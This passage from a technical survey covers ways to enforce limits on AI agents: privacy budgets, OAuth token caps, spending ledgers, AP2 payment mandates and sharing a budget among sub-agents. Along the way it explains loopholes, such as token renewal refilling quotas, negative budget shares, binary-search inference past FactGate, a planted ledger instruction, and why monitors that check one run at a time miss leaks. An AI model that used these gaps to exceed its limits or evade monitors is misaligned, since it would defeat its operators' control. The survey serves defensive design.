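*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) applies these ideas without noise. It gives each approved task a budget of distinct facts, and an agent can't get around the budget by splitting a query into pages, rewording it or retrying. It sets separate limits on the facts an agent receives, the underlying facts the database reads to produce them, and the conditions and results of the agent's queries. In one example, a query returns the identifier and amount for three rows in one department. This counts as six facts received, 12 facts read and two for the query itself. Repeating the query uses no more of the budget. The limit on facts read matters for totals, because a single number can draw on thousands of people's records.

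Wu says that FactGate doesn't limit what an agent can infer. An agent can find a hidden number by repeatedly asking whether it is above the midpoint of a range and halving the range after each answer. Finding a 64-bit number this way takes 64 queries, which the default limit allows. FactGate also handles only a restricted form of database query. It accepted 55% of 40 queries that language models had written and Wu had held out for testing. Queries took 22 to 144 times as long through FactGate as they did when sent directly to the database. That delay may be tolerable for an agent that runs a few reports a day, but probably not for one that handles thousands of tickets.

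### Where noise is no help

The retailer's support agent can't use differential privacy for its main job, because it needs to know, for example, that a particular customer is owed $40. If refunds can be as high as $500, protecting the amount at ε = 0.1 would require noise averaging $5,000 in size. Lowering the noise doesn't help, because differential privacy requires the answer to look much the same whatever the customer's record contains, and the agent needs an answer that depends entirely on that record.

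An agent that writes reports could use noisy totals, but its budget would run out. At one query a week and ε = 0.1 per query, a budget of 1 lasts ten weeks. The retailer can't just refill the budget, because anyone who kept the old answers can combine them with new ones. It can reuse an old answer without using any of the budget, since repeating the same noisy number reveals nothing more. It can also set a new budget for data about new orders, but a customer who keeps ordering then loses a little more privacy with each new budget.

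An ε value can also be misleading when it applies to each record separately. If the retailer's database has one row per order and the system protects each row at ε = 0.1, a customer with 12 orders has weaker protection, at ε = 1.2. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of agents that remember things about their users, gives the general rule that when one fact appears in k records, ε becomes kε and δ grows even faster. A medical restriction might end up in such an agent's saved memory, its revised instructions and a summary of an earlier conversation, so the ε for any one copy would understate the total privacy loss.

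There is no agreed value for ε. The meaning of a given value follows from the definition, but whether a rise from 50% to 73% certainty is acceptable depends on the secret and on who might learn it. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), which applies a leakage budget to language models, concludes that users should base ε on the risk of inference they are willing to accept. This is sensible, but few people know what level of risk they would accept. Some researchers start from the task instead, fixing how accurate the answer must be and then giving up as little privacy as possible to reach that accuracy.

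### Budgets for whole agent sessions

Accounting for privacy loss across a whole agent session is an open problem, according to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026). A session may include a database query, a document search, a note saved to memory and a message to another agent. No framework combines a privacy budget with the access decisions and other protections that apply during the session. Lahjouji and Colaco call this the field's most important technical gap.

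The retailer would run into this problem quickly. Suppose an agent uses 0.3 of its budget on noisy counts and then opens one customer's record to answer a ticket. The remaining 0.7 gives that customer no protection from the agent, which has already read the full record. What the agent read can also influence its later queries. *PIMENTO* (2026), a system that translates questions in ordinary language into noisy database queries, points out that if the choice of query depends on private data, the choice itself must be differentially private. An agent that chooses a query based on raw records reveals something about them through that choice, however much noise the answer contains.

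Several recent systems manage a budget over part of a session. *Private-RAG* (2025) uses a privacy filter to answer many questions about a private document collection under a single total budget. *DP-MemView* (2026) covers repeated reads of an agent's long-term memory with one privacy guarantee for the whole conversation. *AVEC* (2025) proposes drawing each query's ε from a capped allowance for the user.

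*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary et al., 2026) reports the most detailed results. In its scenario, an agent sends a patient's test results to an outside diagnostic service that may request the same value repeatedly. If the agent adds fresh noise each time, the service can average it out. With ε = 0.1, the service's estimates of the patient's values were off by 10.2% after one query and 3.2% after 16. The paper's method, RootGuard, adds noise to each value once, saves the result and uses it for every later answer, including anything the agent calculates from it. With RootGuard, the service's error stayed at 11.9% however often it asked.

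Saving the values also made the diagnoses more accurate, because the agent could use its whole budget on a few numbers instead of spreading it over many answers. With the same total budget, the average error in the final medical scores was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise. In a test of 21,600 sessions where the language model GPT-5.4 nano ran the conversations, the errors were 7.6% and 22.2%. The method assumes that the agent correctly identifies every sensitive value at the start and that the values stay the same. A customer's balance, for example, changes with each payment, so every new balance would need new noise and more of the budget.

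Text is harder to protect than numbers. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, a small model on the user's own computer reads private documents and gets help from a larger model in the cloud, which sees the answer but not the documents. A ledger records how much each answer could reveal, in natural-log units like those of ε. The paper tests this system by planting a secret code with a million possible values and asking questions meant to extract it. Without a budget, the combined system gave away the code in 46 of 48 cases. With one method of enforcing the budget, it never gave away the code at a limit of 4 or 16 units.

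The theory guarantees much less than this. With a limit of 4 units, somebody could still have up to a 34% chance of guessing the code. With a limit of 16, the theory guarantees nothing, because the code contains only 13.8 units of information. The median answer used 10 units, so a limit low enough for a strong guarantee would interfere with most ordinary answers.

*PlanTwin* (2026) uses a disclosure budget instead of a formal guarantee, and sets one for each object, such as a document, that a cloud planner might need to know about. In a 58-task session, the planner used up the budgets in all ten areas tested, and the system excluded eight objects because they would have exceeded their limits. Plan quality fell only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767 on the paper's scale. In some areas it rose, because the planner could still use what it had learned in earlier tasks.

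## Writing a budget into an agent's credentials

In most of the systems described so far, whoever holds the data also sets the agent's limit and keeps the count. This is harder when an agent deals with several companies. If the retailer's agent also books deliveries and pays suppliers, each company it deals with needs to know how much the retailer allows. One solution is to write the limit into the token the agent presents. Several authors have drafted formats for this, and the main difficulty in all of them is deciding who keeps the count.

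### Limits inside a token

The Agent Authorization Profile (AAP), Cruz's draft extension of OAuth, replaces short scopes such as "read" with a list of permitted actions, each with its own constraints. The authorization server signs the list as part of the token, and the resource server enforces it. In one example, an agent researching an article may search a single website up to 50 times an hour and save drafts in a publishing system, but needs a person's approval to publish them.

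The token can cap requests per minute, hour or day. The per-minute cap uses a sliding window, while the hourly and daily caps use fixed windows and also count failed requests. The token can also cap the size of each response in bytes. If the token and a company-wide policy set different limits, the lower one applies. But if a token lists the same action twice, the server uses the first entry that matches, so a strict limit listed after a loose one has no effect.

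Cruz offers these caps as a defence against valid actions at harmful volume, such as spam, abusive scraping and the mass creation of resources. They could stop an agent from sending thousands of emails, but reading is harder to limit. Under Cruz's sample values of 50 requests an hour and 10 megabytes per response, an agent could copy all 40,000 of the retailer's customer records in eight requests, assuming 2 kilobytes per record. The retailer would have to set the caps much lower. For example, caps of 8 kilobytes per response and 1,000 requests a day would limit the agent to 4,000 records a day. None of the standard constraints counts records or people, or sets a total for the whole task, though organizations can add their own constraints.

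### A daily quota that refills 30 times a day

The daily cap has a more serious flaw because each new token starts a new count. Under Cruz's draft, the resource server keeps a separate count for each token and should clear it when the token expires. Cruz also recommends that agents replace a token once 80% of its lifetime has passed, which is after 48 minutes for a one-hour token. An agent that follows this advice uses 30 tokens a day (1,440 minutes / 48), so a quota of 1,000 requests a day becomes 30,000.

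The flaw gets worse as the actions get riskier, because Cruz recommends shorter lifetimes for riskier permissions:

| What the token allows | Recommended lifetime | Tokens used per day | Requests possible under a 1,000-a-day quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | 60 minutes | 30 | 30,000 |
| Reading internal data | 30 minutes | 60 | 60,000 |
| Low-risk changes | 15 minutes | 120 | 120,000 |
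| High-risk changes or deletions | 5 minutes | 360 | 360,000 |

Short token lifetimes multiply the quota here because each new token comes with a fresh quota, though they are normally a sensible precaution, since a stolen token stops working sooner. An agent that reads one customer's record per request could copy all 40,000 in under 16 hours without exceeding its limit of 1,000 a day. Cruz recommends that authorization servers watch for sudden surges in new tokens, but an agent that renews on schedule wouldn't cause one.

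AAP tokens also carry a task identifier, so the resource server could fix the problem fairly simply by counting requests by task and keeping the count when a token expires. This works only if the agent can't open new tasks for itself.

Cruz's draft expired on August 11, 2026. It was an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standard. Such drafts expire after six months unless the author updates them. The IETF has not endorsed this draft or the ones by Kumar and Schrock discussed next, and none of them is a standard.

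### Why a token cannot keep the count

A server verifies a token by its signature, which the issuer calculates from the token's exact contents. Suppose a token allows an agent to spend $2,500, and the agent spends $900. If anyone other than the issuer changes the limit to the remaining $1,600, the signature will no longer match and servers will reject the token. The issuer can sign a new token for $1,600, but the agent still has the old one, and a server that checks only the signature will accept it. Gift cards avoid this problem by carrying only an ID number, while the shop's computer stores the balance.

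*Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, a March draft by Kumar (2026), tried to use both. The token could include the budget remaining when the server issued it, but that figure soon goes out of date. A token issued with 5,000 remaining will still show 5,000 after the agent has spent 4,900. Kumar therefore made the figure advisory, as a quick first check, and had the authorization server keep the real balance. In the draft's example, a user's grant has a budget of $10,000, and a travel service deducts $250 for a flight, leaving $9,750. Because the budget belongs to the grant, renewing the token doesn't refill it.

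Kumar also required the deduction to be atomic, meaning that the database checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one indivisible step. This prevents overspending like that in AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap, because the database checks each request against a balance reduced by the earlier ones. Any count that an agent can increase through parallel calls, including a count of customers' records, needs the same protection.

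This design depends on each service to report what the agent spends. If an airline takes a payment without deducting it, the remaining budget doesn't change. The draft also provided for alerts when an agent had used 50%, 80% and 100% of its budget, but these wouldn't account for that payment either.

By August, the next version of the draft, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), had dropped the budget and covered only the issuing, delegation and renewal of tokens. Kumar excluded budget ledgers, payments and audit storage because they need their own specifications and security analysis. The new version also recommends stating financial limits in a structured form that includes the currency, instead of as a bare number. Separating budget tracking from token handling is reasonable, but it leaves services without a common way to report spending under the profile.

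### A $2,500 budget, step by step

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes such a ledger in detail. A signed receipt states what the agent may do, its total budget and when the permission expires. A database keeps the balance, and every program that can act on the receipt must use the same database. Schrock considers the two inseparable and calls a receipt without the database "replayable budget metadata". If two separate databases accepted the same $2,500 receipt, the agent could spend $2,500 through each.

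The database calculates the balance as

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Each purchase has three stages:

1. **Reservation.** The database checks that the permission is still valid, that it hasn't seen this purchase's identifier before, and that the price is no more than the remaining budget. It then reserves the money. All of this happens in one atomic step.
2. **Execution.** Immediately before the program contacts the seller, the database checks the permission again and moves the money from "reserved" to "consumed". If someone has revoked the permission in the meantime, the purchase stops there and the money returns to the budget.
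3. **Final accounting.** The program records that the purchase succeeded or that its outcome is uncertain. Neither result changes the balance, because the database has already counted the money as consumed.

Schrock's sample receipt has a budget of $2,500 and lasts 24 hours. Suppose an agent uses it to order $900 of packaging and then $1,100 of labels, but the label supplier never replies. The agent then tries to order $600 of tape.

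| Event | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Database reserves $900 for packaging | $0 | $900 | $1,600 |
| Agent sends the packaging order, which succeeds | $900 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Database reserves $1,100 for labels | $900 | $1,100 | $500 |
| Agent sends the label order, which times out | $2,000 | $0 | $500 |
| Agent asks for $600 for tape; database refuses | $2,000 | $0 | $500 |

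The $1,100 stays charged because nobody knows whether the supplier received the order. If the database restored it to the budget, the agent could order the labels again. If the first order had also gone through, the agent would have spent $900 + $1,100 + $1,100 = $3,100, which is $600 over budget.

This caution can make unspent money unusable. Under the draft's rules, money can return to the budget only while it is still reserved. Even if the supplier later confirms that no order arrived, the agent can't use the $1,100, and someone would have to issue a new budget. An unreliable supplier could use up the whole $2,500 without delivering anything. Schrock considers this safer than letting the agent spend the same money twice, which seems right for payments. This should happen less often with customer records, because the server that keeps the count can usually tell whether it sent the record.

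Version 06 of the draft, dated September 9, 2026, was still active in early December. Schrock's company has built a prototype that passed the company's own tests for overspending and simultaneous purchases. According to Schrock's draft, the prototype doesn't yet implement several required parts, including the revocation check just before execution. Nobody has built an independent version, and there is no record of use in production.

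### When the agent asks again

The database rejects a second purchase with the same identifier, but an agent could resubmit the label order under a new identifier. Schrock requires callers to look up the original order instead. If an agent ignored this rule and the budget were large enough, the database would accept the repeat order. Schrock leaves checks for duplicate actions to each company.

Agents often propose an action again when they can't tell whether it succeeded. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, and left the outcome of each action unclear. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation went missing, 46% after a timeout, 31% when the result was ambiguous and 24% after a restart or a handover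 to another agent.

Retrying after a lost confirmation is often sensible, so these rates aren't evidence of misbehaviour, but they do show the weakness of single-use tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the system issues a token, and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. When the agent asks again, the system issues a second single-use token, and the user pays $1,000 in total. In the tests, single-use tokens stopped every attempt to reuse an old token, but the system issued a new one for every repeated request.

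The paper's system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the action and the user's confirmation. A repeated request is matched to the existing record, no matter how many tokens the agent has received. Each permitted use moves from Issued to Prepared to Committed, much like Schrock's three stages. Each use also has a fixed key, which is sent to the outside service with the request. A service that recognizes the key returns its earlier result instead of repeating the action.

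This would also solve the problem with the labels. The agent could resend the order with the same key, and the supplier would either report the original order or process it for the first time. Either way there would be one order, and nobody would have to guess what happened to the $1,100. The method fails if the supplier ignores such keys, and Xu and colleagues got duplicates when they tested it with a service that did.

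When services recognized the keys, CapLease never exceeded its budget in 7,896 tests with limits of one, two, five or ten uses. It also caused no duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software partway through. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records and rules did equally well in the comparison tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the lasting record and putting more information in the token doesn't add to it. Keeping the record took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action, which is negligible for an agent making ten calls a second.

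A repeated request is harder to recognize when the agent words it differently. Rules written for each tool can identify requests that have the same effect. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent requests, such rules reduced the share that went unmatched from 13.9% to 0.9%. They suit actions that a user confirms individually, such as a $40 refund. They are less useful for limiting how many different customers' records an agent may read, because each read is a new action.

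### When the cost is known only afterwards

Reserving the right amount requires knowing the price beforehand. A shopping agent usually knows it, but an agent paying for its own use of a language model doesn't, because the cost depends on how much the model writes. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose limits on this kind of spending. They mention a team whose two agents spent eleven days stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

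Ye and Tan propose a contract that lists several budgets for a task, for example 100,000 model tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 in other costs, along with a time limit. A monitor outside the agent adds up the use after each action and stops the agent when any budget runs out. It can't stop a call that is already under way, so a single large call can exceed the limit. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 model tokens had used 56,000, or 40% too many, by the time the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan still count this as a success because the monitor ended a runaway task.

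With a monitor that checks only between calls, the total can reach almost

budget + cost of the largest possible call

To keep the total within the budget, the monitor would have to reserve the most that each call could use before the call starts, as *Agent libOS* does. If one call could use up to 20,000 model tokens, an agent with a budget of 40,000 couldn't start another call after using more than 20,000, and much of its budget might go unused. Capping the length of each answer reduces the unused amount.

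Ye and Tan's largest experiment compared agents with and without contracts on 70 programming problems:

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Average model tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The 90% saving can't be credited to the token limit alone, because agents with contracts also had half as many rounds and saw a running total of their use, and on average they used only about 7% of their allowance. The fall in problems solved was not statistically significant, but with 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss. The result supports limits on repeated work in general but offers little guidance on where to set a token budget.

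### Payment mandates

Payments are the most developed case of a limit that travels with an agent's credentials, and one of the easiest, because money has standard units, the price is usually known in advance, and banks already keep running balances. The main example is AP2, a protocol that Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework as the starting point for FIDO's own specifications. That gives AP2 much stronger backing than the individual Internet-Drafts, though FIDO is still developing its specifications.

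Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves the exact order if they are present. Otherwise, they sign an "open mandate" in advance that limits what the agent may buy, and the agent later signs a "closed mandate" for one particular order. The credential provider checks the order against the user's limits before releasing a payment credential. If a card network is involved, it also checks the order against those limits.

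AP2's *Payment Mandate* document defines the available limits, which include an amount range for each payment, a list of allowed sellers, a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. Suppose a user combines the document's sample values in one mandate that lets an agent reorder pet food once a month, up to 12 times, for at most $100.50 per order and $1,000 in total. Twelve orders at the maximum price would cost $1,206, so the budget runs out first. Nine such orders cost $904.50, and the credential provider should refuse a tenth because it would bring the total to $1,005.

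To do that, the provider has to know how much the agent has already spent. AP2's rule is to add the new payment to the total of earlier ones, compare the result with the budget, and update the total after approval. The rule doesn't require the check and update to be atomic, so two orders submitted at once could both pass even if the budget covers only one. A careful provider would prevent this, but the protocol would be safer if it required providers to do so.

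AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives notice that the previous attempt failed. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several different orders with one mandate. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker could ignore the rule, so the user's protection depends on the companies that check the payments.

Confusion over units could also cause errors. The Payment Mandate document defines the limit on each payment as a whole number of cents, but its short example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. A longer example uses 20000 to mean $200. The budget's definition gives a currency but doesn't specify dollars or cents. If a user's software wrote a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and the provider read it as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. Schrock's receipts avoid this by including the number of decimal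 places, so 250000 with two decimal places can only mean $2,500.

A further problem arises when more than one company handles the payments. AP2 lets a user allow several payment methods under one mandate, such as a card and a bank account. If different companies provide them and each tracks only its own payments, the agent could spend $1,000 through each. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework in early September 2026 that begins to address this, and asked for comments by the end of the month. EMVCo thinks recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may require a shared record of what the user authorized, which every company involved could consult. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, conventional payment authorization was not designed to provide this.

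Some software already reads these limits but does not enforce all of them. FariGate, a gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, records the user's budget and payment frequency as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcing them across payments as a future feature. Until that feature is added, an agent could exceed a $1,000 budget signed by a user who relies on the gateway, and the user could only prove it afterwards.

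## Keeping one limit across many runs and many agents

A limit can also fail when an agent divides its work. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to find every customer who was charged twice last Tuesday, and lets the agent read at most 100 records. The agent starts ten sub-agents to search in parallel and gives each a token with the same cap. If the server counts each token separately, the ten can read 1,000 records without any one exceeding its cap. If each sub-agent then starts ten of its own in the same way, the 111 agents can together read 11,100 records.

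### Copying a limit and splitting it

The agent in this example copied its limit. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for showing which agent is acting for whom, treats budgets the same way. An agent that delegates a task can allow the next agent to spend up to, say, 50 cents. This ceiling applies to one token, and the protocol keeps no running balance, so the software that runs the agents has to add up their spending. Narrowing the scope doesn't prevent overspending either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two sub-agents with the same narrow scope gain no new kind of access, but both can spend the same last dollar.

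The alternative is to split the limit, so that whatever a parent agent gives away comes out of its own allowance. At every level, the shares have to satisfy a conservation rule:

parent's own use + children's shares ≤ parent's limit

With a limit of 100 records, a parent agent could give each of ten sub-agents nine records and keep ten for itself. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the original limit holds across any number of levels if each parent's own use and its children's shares add up to no more than the parent's share. An agent with no children uses at most its own share, so a parent and its children together use at most the parent's share, and the same argument applies at each level up to the top. Software can check the shares in a single pass before any agent starts work.

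The proof also assumes that each agent stays within its share. Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 model tokens on each topic. The shares never added up to more than the total, but one agent exceeded its share by 16,000 tokens. If the shares had added up to the full 100,000 and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the team would have used 116,000. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the total as a reserve, which here would be 10,000–15,000 tokens, slightly less than the excess.

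A limit stored as a number is easy to copy by accident, because a program can copy numbers freely. *Token Budgets* proposes a budget object in the programming language Rust that a program can move but not copy. The compiler rejects any code in which a parent agent hands the object to a sub-agent and then tries to spend it. This protection works only inside one program, and any code with access to the function that creates budgets can still create a new one.

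### A negative share

*Concordat* splits budgets while the agents are running. When a parent agent hands work to a new child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. A parent with a limit on tool calls can't create a child without one, because the parent could then escape its limit by delegating.

Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts. A parent with 100 tool calls could therefore give a child −900, leaving itself with

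100 − (−900) = 1,000

The child's allowance was now −900, so it could make no calls, but the parent could make 1,000. The two allowances still added up to 100, so a check on the sum would not have caught the error. The conservation rule works only if no share is negative. The next version requires every amount to be finite and at least zero.

The published experiments on *Concordat* tested a different feature, which withholds tools that change data until the customer confirms. They used 50 simulated airline tasks in which the customers resisted confirming. A standard agent running GPT-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the agent using the library made none. This supports enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't show how well agents work with split budgets.

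### Letting agents see the total is not enough

Splitting a budget among sub-agents can leave part of it unused. If one sub-agent finds 30 suspicious payments and the other nine find none, the first runs out after nine records while the others still have 81 between them. Ye and Tan propose returning unused allowance to a common pool when an agent finishes. Another option is for all the agents to use one shared counter, with no fixed shares.

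Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, compared these approaches using a team of three agents that planned, carried out and checked a software task. The team could run 20 commands in total. Each arrangement had five runs, all with the same model:

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| No control on the team's total | 5 of 5 |
| Agents could see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
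| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 commands | 0 of 5 |

Without any control, the teams ran 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the total cut the median from 70 to 29, but most teams still went over the limit. Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, though the difference between showing the total and enforcing it was statistically significant. Enforcement did not reduce the teams' average progress on the task. The teams with fixed quotas made more progress than those with a shared counter, but the shared-counter teams also had to meet an extra sign-off requirement, so the comparison isn't fair.

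An earlier experiment by Heng failed because the limit applied to commands but the software counted entries in an internal ledger. The teams ran between 22 and 67 commands without triggering the limit. The retailer could make the same mistake by capping the number of sub-agents when it cares about the number of customers.

Agents also have to be able to reach a shared counter. Zhu and Wang prove that if a network failure separates two groups of agents, leaving the last unit of a shared budget available to both creates a risk that both will spend it. During the failure, agents can safely use only shares handed out beforehand. A parent can't simply take back the share of a sub-agent that has stopped replying, because the sub-agent may already have spent it. Schrock's database keeps an uncertain payment charged for the same reason.

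An allowance can also be counted twice when branches of the work come back together. Suppose two sub-agents send their findings to a reviewer, along with references to the same allowance of 50 records. If the reviewer's software adds the references, it will show an allowance of 100. Zhu and Wang therefore require proof that two allowances are separate before anyone combines them. They checked their design with automated model checking and with two database processes that they deliberately crashed, but not with language models or in production.

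### Limits that shrink along a chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings for a chain of agents that delegate to one another: the length of the chain, the estimated damage the agents could do, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains, and computing cost. A ceiling can stay the same or fall with each delegation, but it can never rise. Each new agent also inherits the usage of earlier agents in the chain, so delegating doesn't restart the count.

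The damage ceiling comes closest to a limit on customer records. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1, and in Muruaga's illustrative figures a customer's personal record scores 0.72. Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 10 and has already used 4. It has 6 left, enough to open eight more records. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% with each delegation, so a sub-agent would have a ceiling of 7 and 3 left, enough for four records. The next agent would have a ceiling of 4.9 and 0.9 left, enough for one.

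Muruaga proves that no agent in the chain can reach more than the agent above it. But the proof covers a single line of delegation and doesn't limit the total across sub-agents with the same parent. If the first agent can open only eight records but creates ten sub-agents that can each open four, the sub-agents can open 40 between them. Keeping one count for the whole session would prevent this, but the theorem doesn't require it.

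The system gave the expected result in all 99 of Muruaga's delegation scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. In the public benchmark AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, to imitate a model that an attacker fully controls. The system stopped all attempts to send data out, which had succeeded in 75–100% of cases without it, depending on the attack and the domain. In separate runs, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 when nobody could.

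Those results come mostly from rules against combining actions, such as reading private data and then emailing someone outside the company. The numerical ceilings played a smaller part in the tests. In one attack, an agent attempted three transfers when the limit was two, and the system blocked it.

### What one run can reveal

A cap is a safety property in the computer science sense. If a run exceeds the cap, a finite part of its history is enough to show the breach, and nothing later can undo it. With a cap of 20 customers, the breach occurs when the agent opens the 21st customer's record. A monitor that keeps count can refuse the request to open that record without predicting what the agent will do later.

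A cap across several runs works the same way, as long as one record covers them all. Muruaga's system keeps a separate record for each session. In one test, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed both actions.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues tested a limit within a single run. They gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had agreed to share only a certain amount of information overall. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, but an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the overall limit in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the purpose of the task made no clear difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A monitor that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a monitor,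 so the need for one depends partly on the model.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different kind of violation, which no counter would catch. In its example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell colleagues when the user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free, and another slot is taken by a meeting. The assistant offers slot 10 if that meeting is ordinary and slot 11 if it is a confidential job interview. A colleague who knows this pattern can work out from the offer which kind of meeting it is, even though both offers are true and neither mentions the interview.

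Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a comparison between two runs:

same request and same free/busy times → same offer

A single run can't break a rule about pairs of runs, so a monitor that checks each run alone and never blocks a compliant run can't enforce that rule. Replacing the monitor with a more capable model won't help if it still checks runs one at a time.

An experiment with nine language models acting as monitors showed this. When the models checked the steps one at a time, eight never blocked the calendar example in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17.

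Comparing runs is harder in practice because an agent that picks a free slot at random will also make different offers across runs without revealing anything. An auditor therefore needs many runs to tell a pattern from chance. In 80 audit runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of leaking the reason, so the rate is probably below 3.7%. An initial analysis mistakenly reported a leak because the software was counting a word that happened to appear more often in one set of messages.

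A better solution for the calendar is to give the assistant only the free and busy times, so that it never reads the reasons and can't reveal them. The retailer could do the same with an agent that schedules deliveries by giving it addresses but not complaint histories.

### One state for the whole task

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes keeping one state for all the work on a task, including work by sub-agents. The system checks each action against the agent's identity, the assigned task and what the agents have already accessed. During the task, this history can only remove permissions. Getting them back requires authorization for a new task.

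In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with the retailer's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also contact the payment company's support desk. When the agent requests the report, the system withdraws its access to the support desk before the model reads the contents. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to follow it, the system refuses.

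Silverlock's design holds back sensitive data until every part of the system that enforces the rules has confirmed a new restriction. Otherwise, sub-agents working in parallel could exploit the moment before the restriction takes effect. Waiting for every confirmation would probably be too slow for a count that changes with every record, but it could work for restrictions that change only at a few thresholds. For example, the retailer could withdraw an agent's ability to send email once the agents on its task have read a total of 20 customers' records.

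Silverlock's design also covers agents that carry data from one task to another. Sensitive data can enter a new task only with restrictions at least as strict as those at its source, unless someone authorized has relaxed them. A counter that restarts with each task would lose this information. Silverlock reports no tests of the design.

### Whose limit is it?

Any count that lasts longer than one run has to belong to someone or something. The obvious choices protect against different failures:

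| Count kept for each | What it limits well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Damage by one faulty agent | The operator starts more agents |
| Task | Access beyond what the job needs | Someone opens more tasks |
| User | The combined use of one person's agents | The person opens more accounts |
| Organization | The total taken by all its users | One agent uses up everyone's allowance |

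Using several of these limits together covers most of the gaps. Suppose the retailer runs 50 copies of its support agent, which together handle about 1,000 tickets a day. It could allow one customer per ticket, 30 customers a day per copy and 1,200 a day for all copies combined. A single hijacked copy could then expose at most 30 customers a day. If an attacker managed to start 1,000 copies, the limit per copy would allow 30,000 customers, but the combined limit would stop them at 1,200. However, the attacker could use up the day's combined allowance and leave real customers waiting.

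When an agent serves several people, it can be unclear whose limit a record should count against. In Silverlock's example, Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. If an agent prepares an answer from that data for Alice and reuses it for Bob, it has bypassed Bob's permissions. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved for agents that share context among users. For a quantitative limit, the safest rule is to count a record against the limit of everyone who receives it, even if the agent fetched it only once. Two users can still pool what they receive, as the database users did when they divided their queries.

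### Counting people without tracking them

Limits per person require a reliable link between agents and their owners. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) provides this link through signed credentials. A user can limit how many sessions an agent opens, how many messages it sends and how long it stays active. An agent that coordinates several others has one message budget for all of them.

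The message limit uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. To allow 100 messages, the agent's software starts with a secret number and applies the function 100 times, and the owner signs the final result. With each message, the agent reveals the preceding number in the chain. The recipient applies the function to that number once and checks that the result matches the previously revealed number. The 100th message reveals the original secret, so the agent has no number left to send with another message.

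The system also lets recipients trace each message to the agent's owner, which helps them investigate attacks. But a central provider can infer information about which users and agents interact. Avizheh and colleagues try to minimize this information but don't analyze how much the provider could learn. They also warn that an attacker may clone an agent and pass the copies off as separate identities.

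A company usually has good reason to know which of its own agents opened a customer's file, but tracking agents that belong to the public raises a greater privacy problem. Suppose a court records website limits each person's agents to 50 records a day in total. To apply the limit, the site would have to recognize which agents belong to the same person. It would then have a list of every case that person had looked up, which could reveal a divorce or a dispute with an employer.

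Anonymous rate-limited credentials are one answer to this. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which allows 50 uses a day on the site. For each use, the person's software chooses a number from 1 to 50 that it hasn't used that day. It calculates a tag from this number, the date, the site's name and a secret in the credential. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid and the number is within range without revealing either.

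The site stores the tags and refuses any it has already received that day. A 51st use would have to repeat a number, which would produce a repeated tag. Tags made from different numbers look unrelated, so the site can't tell from them whether two requests came from the same person.

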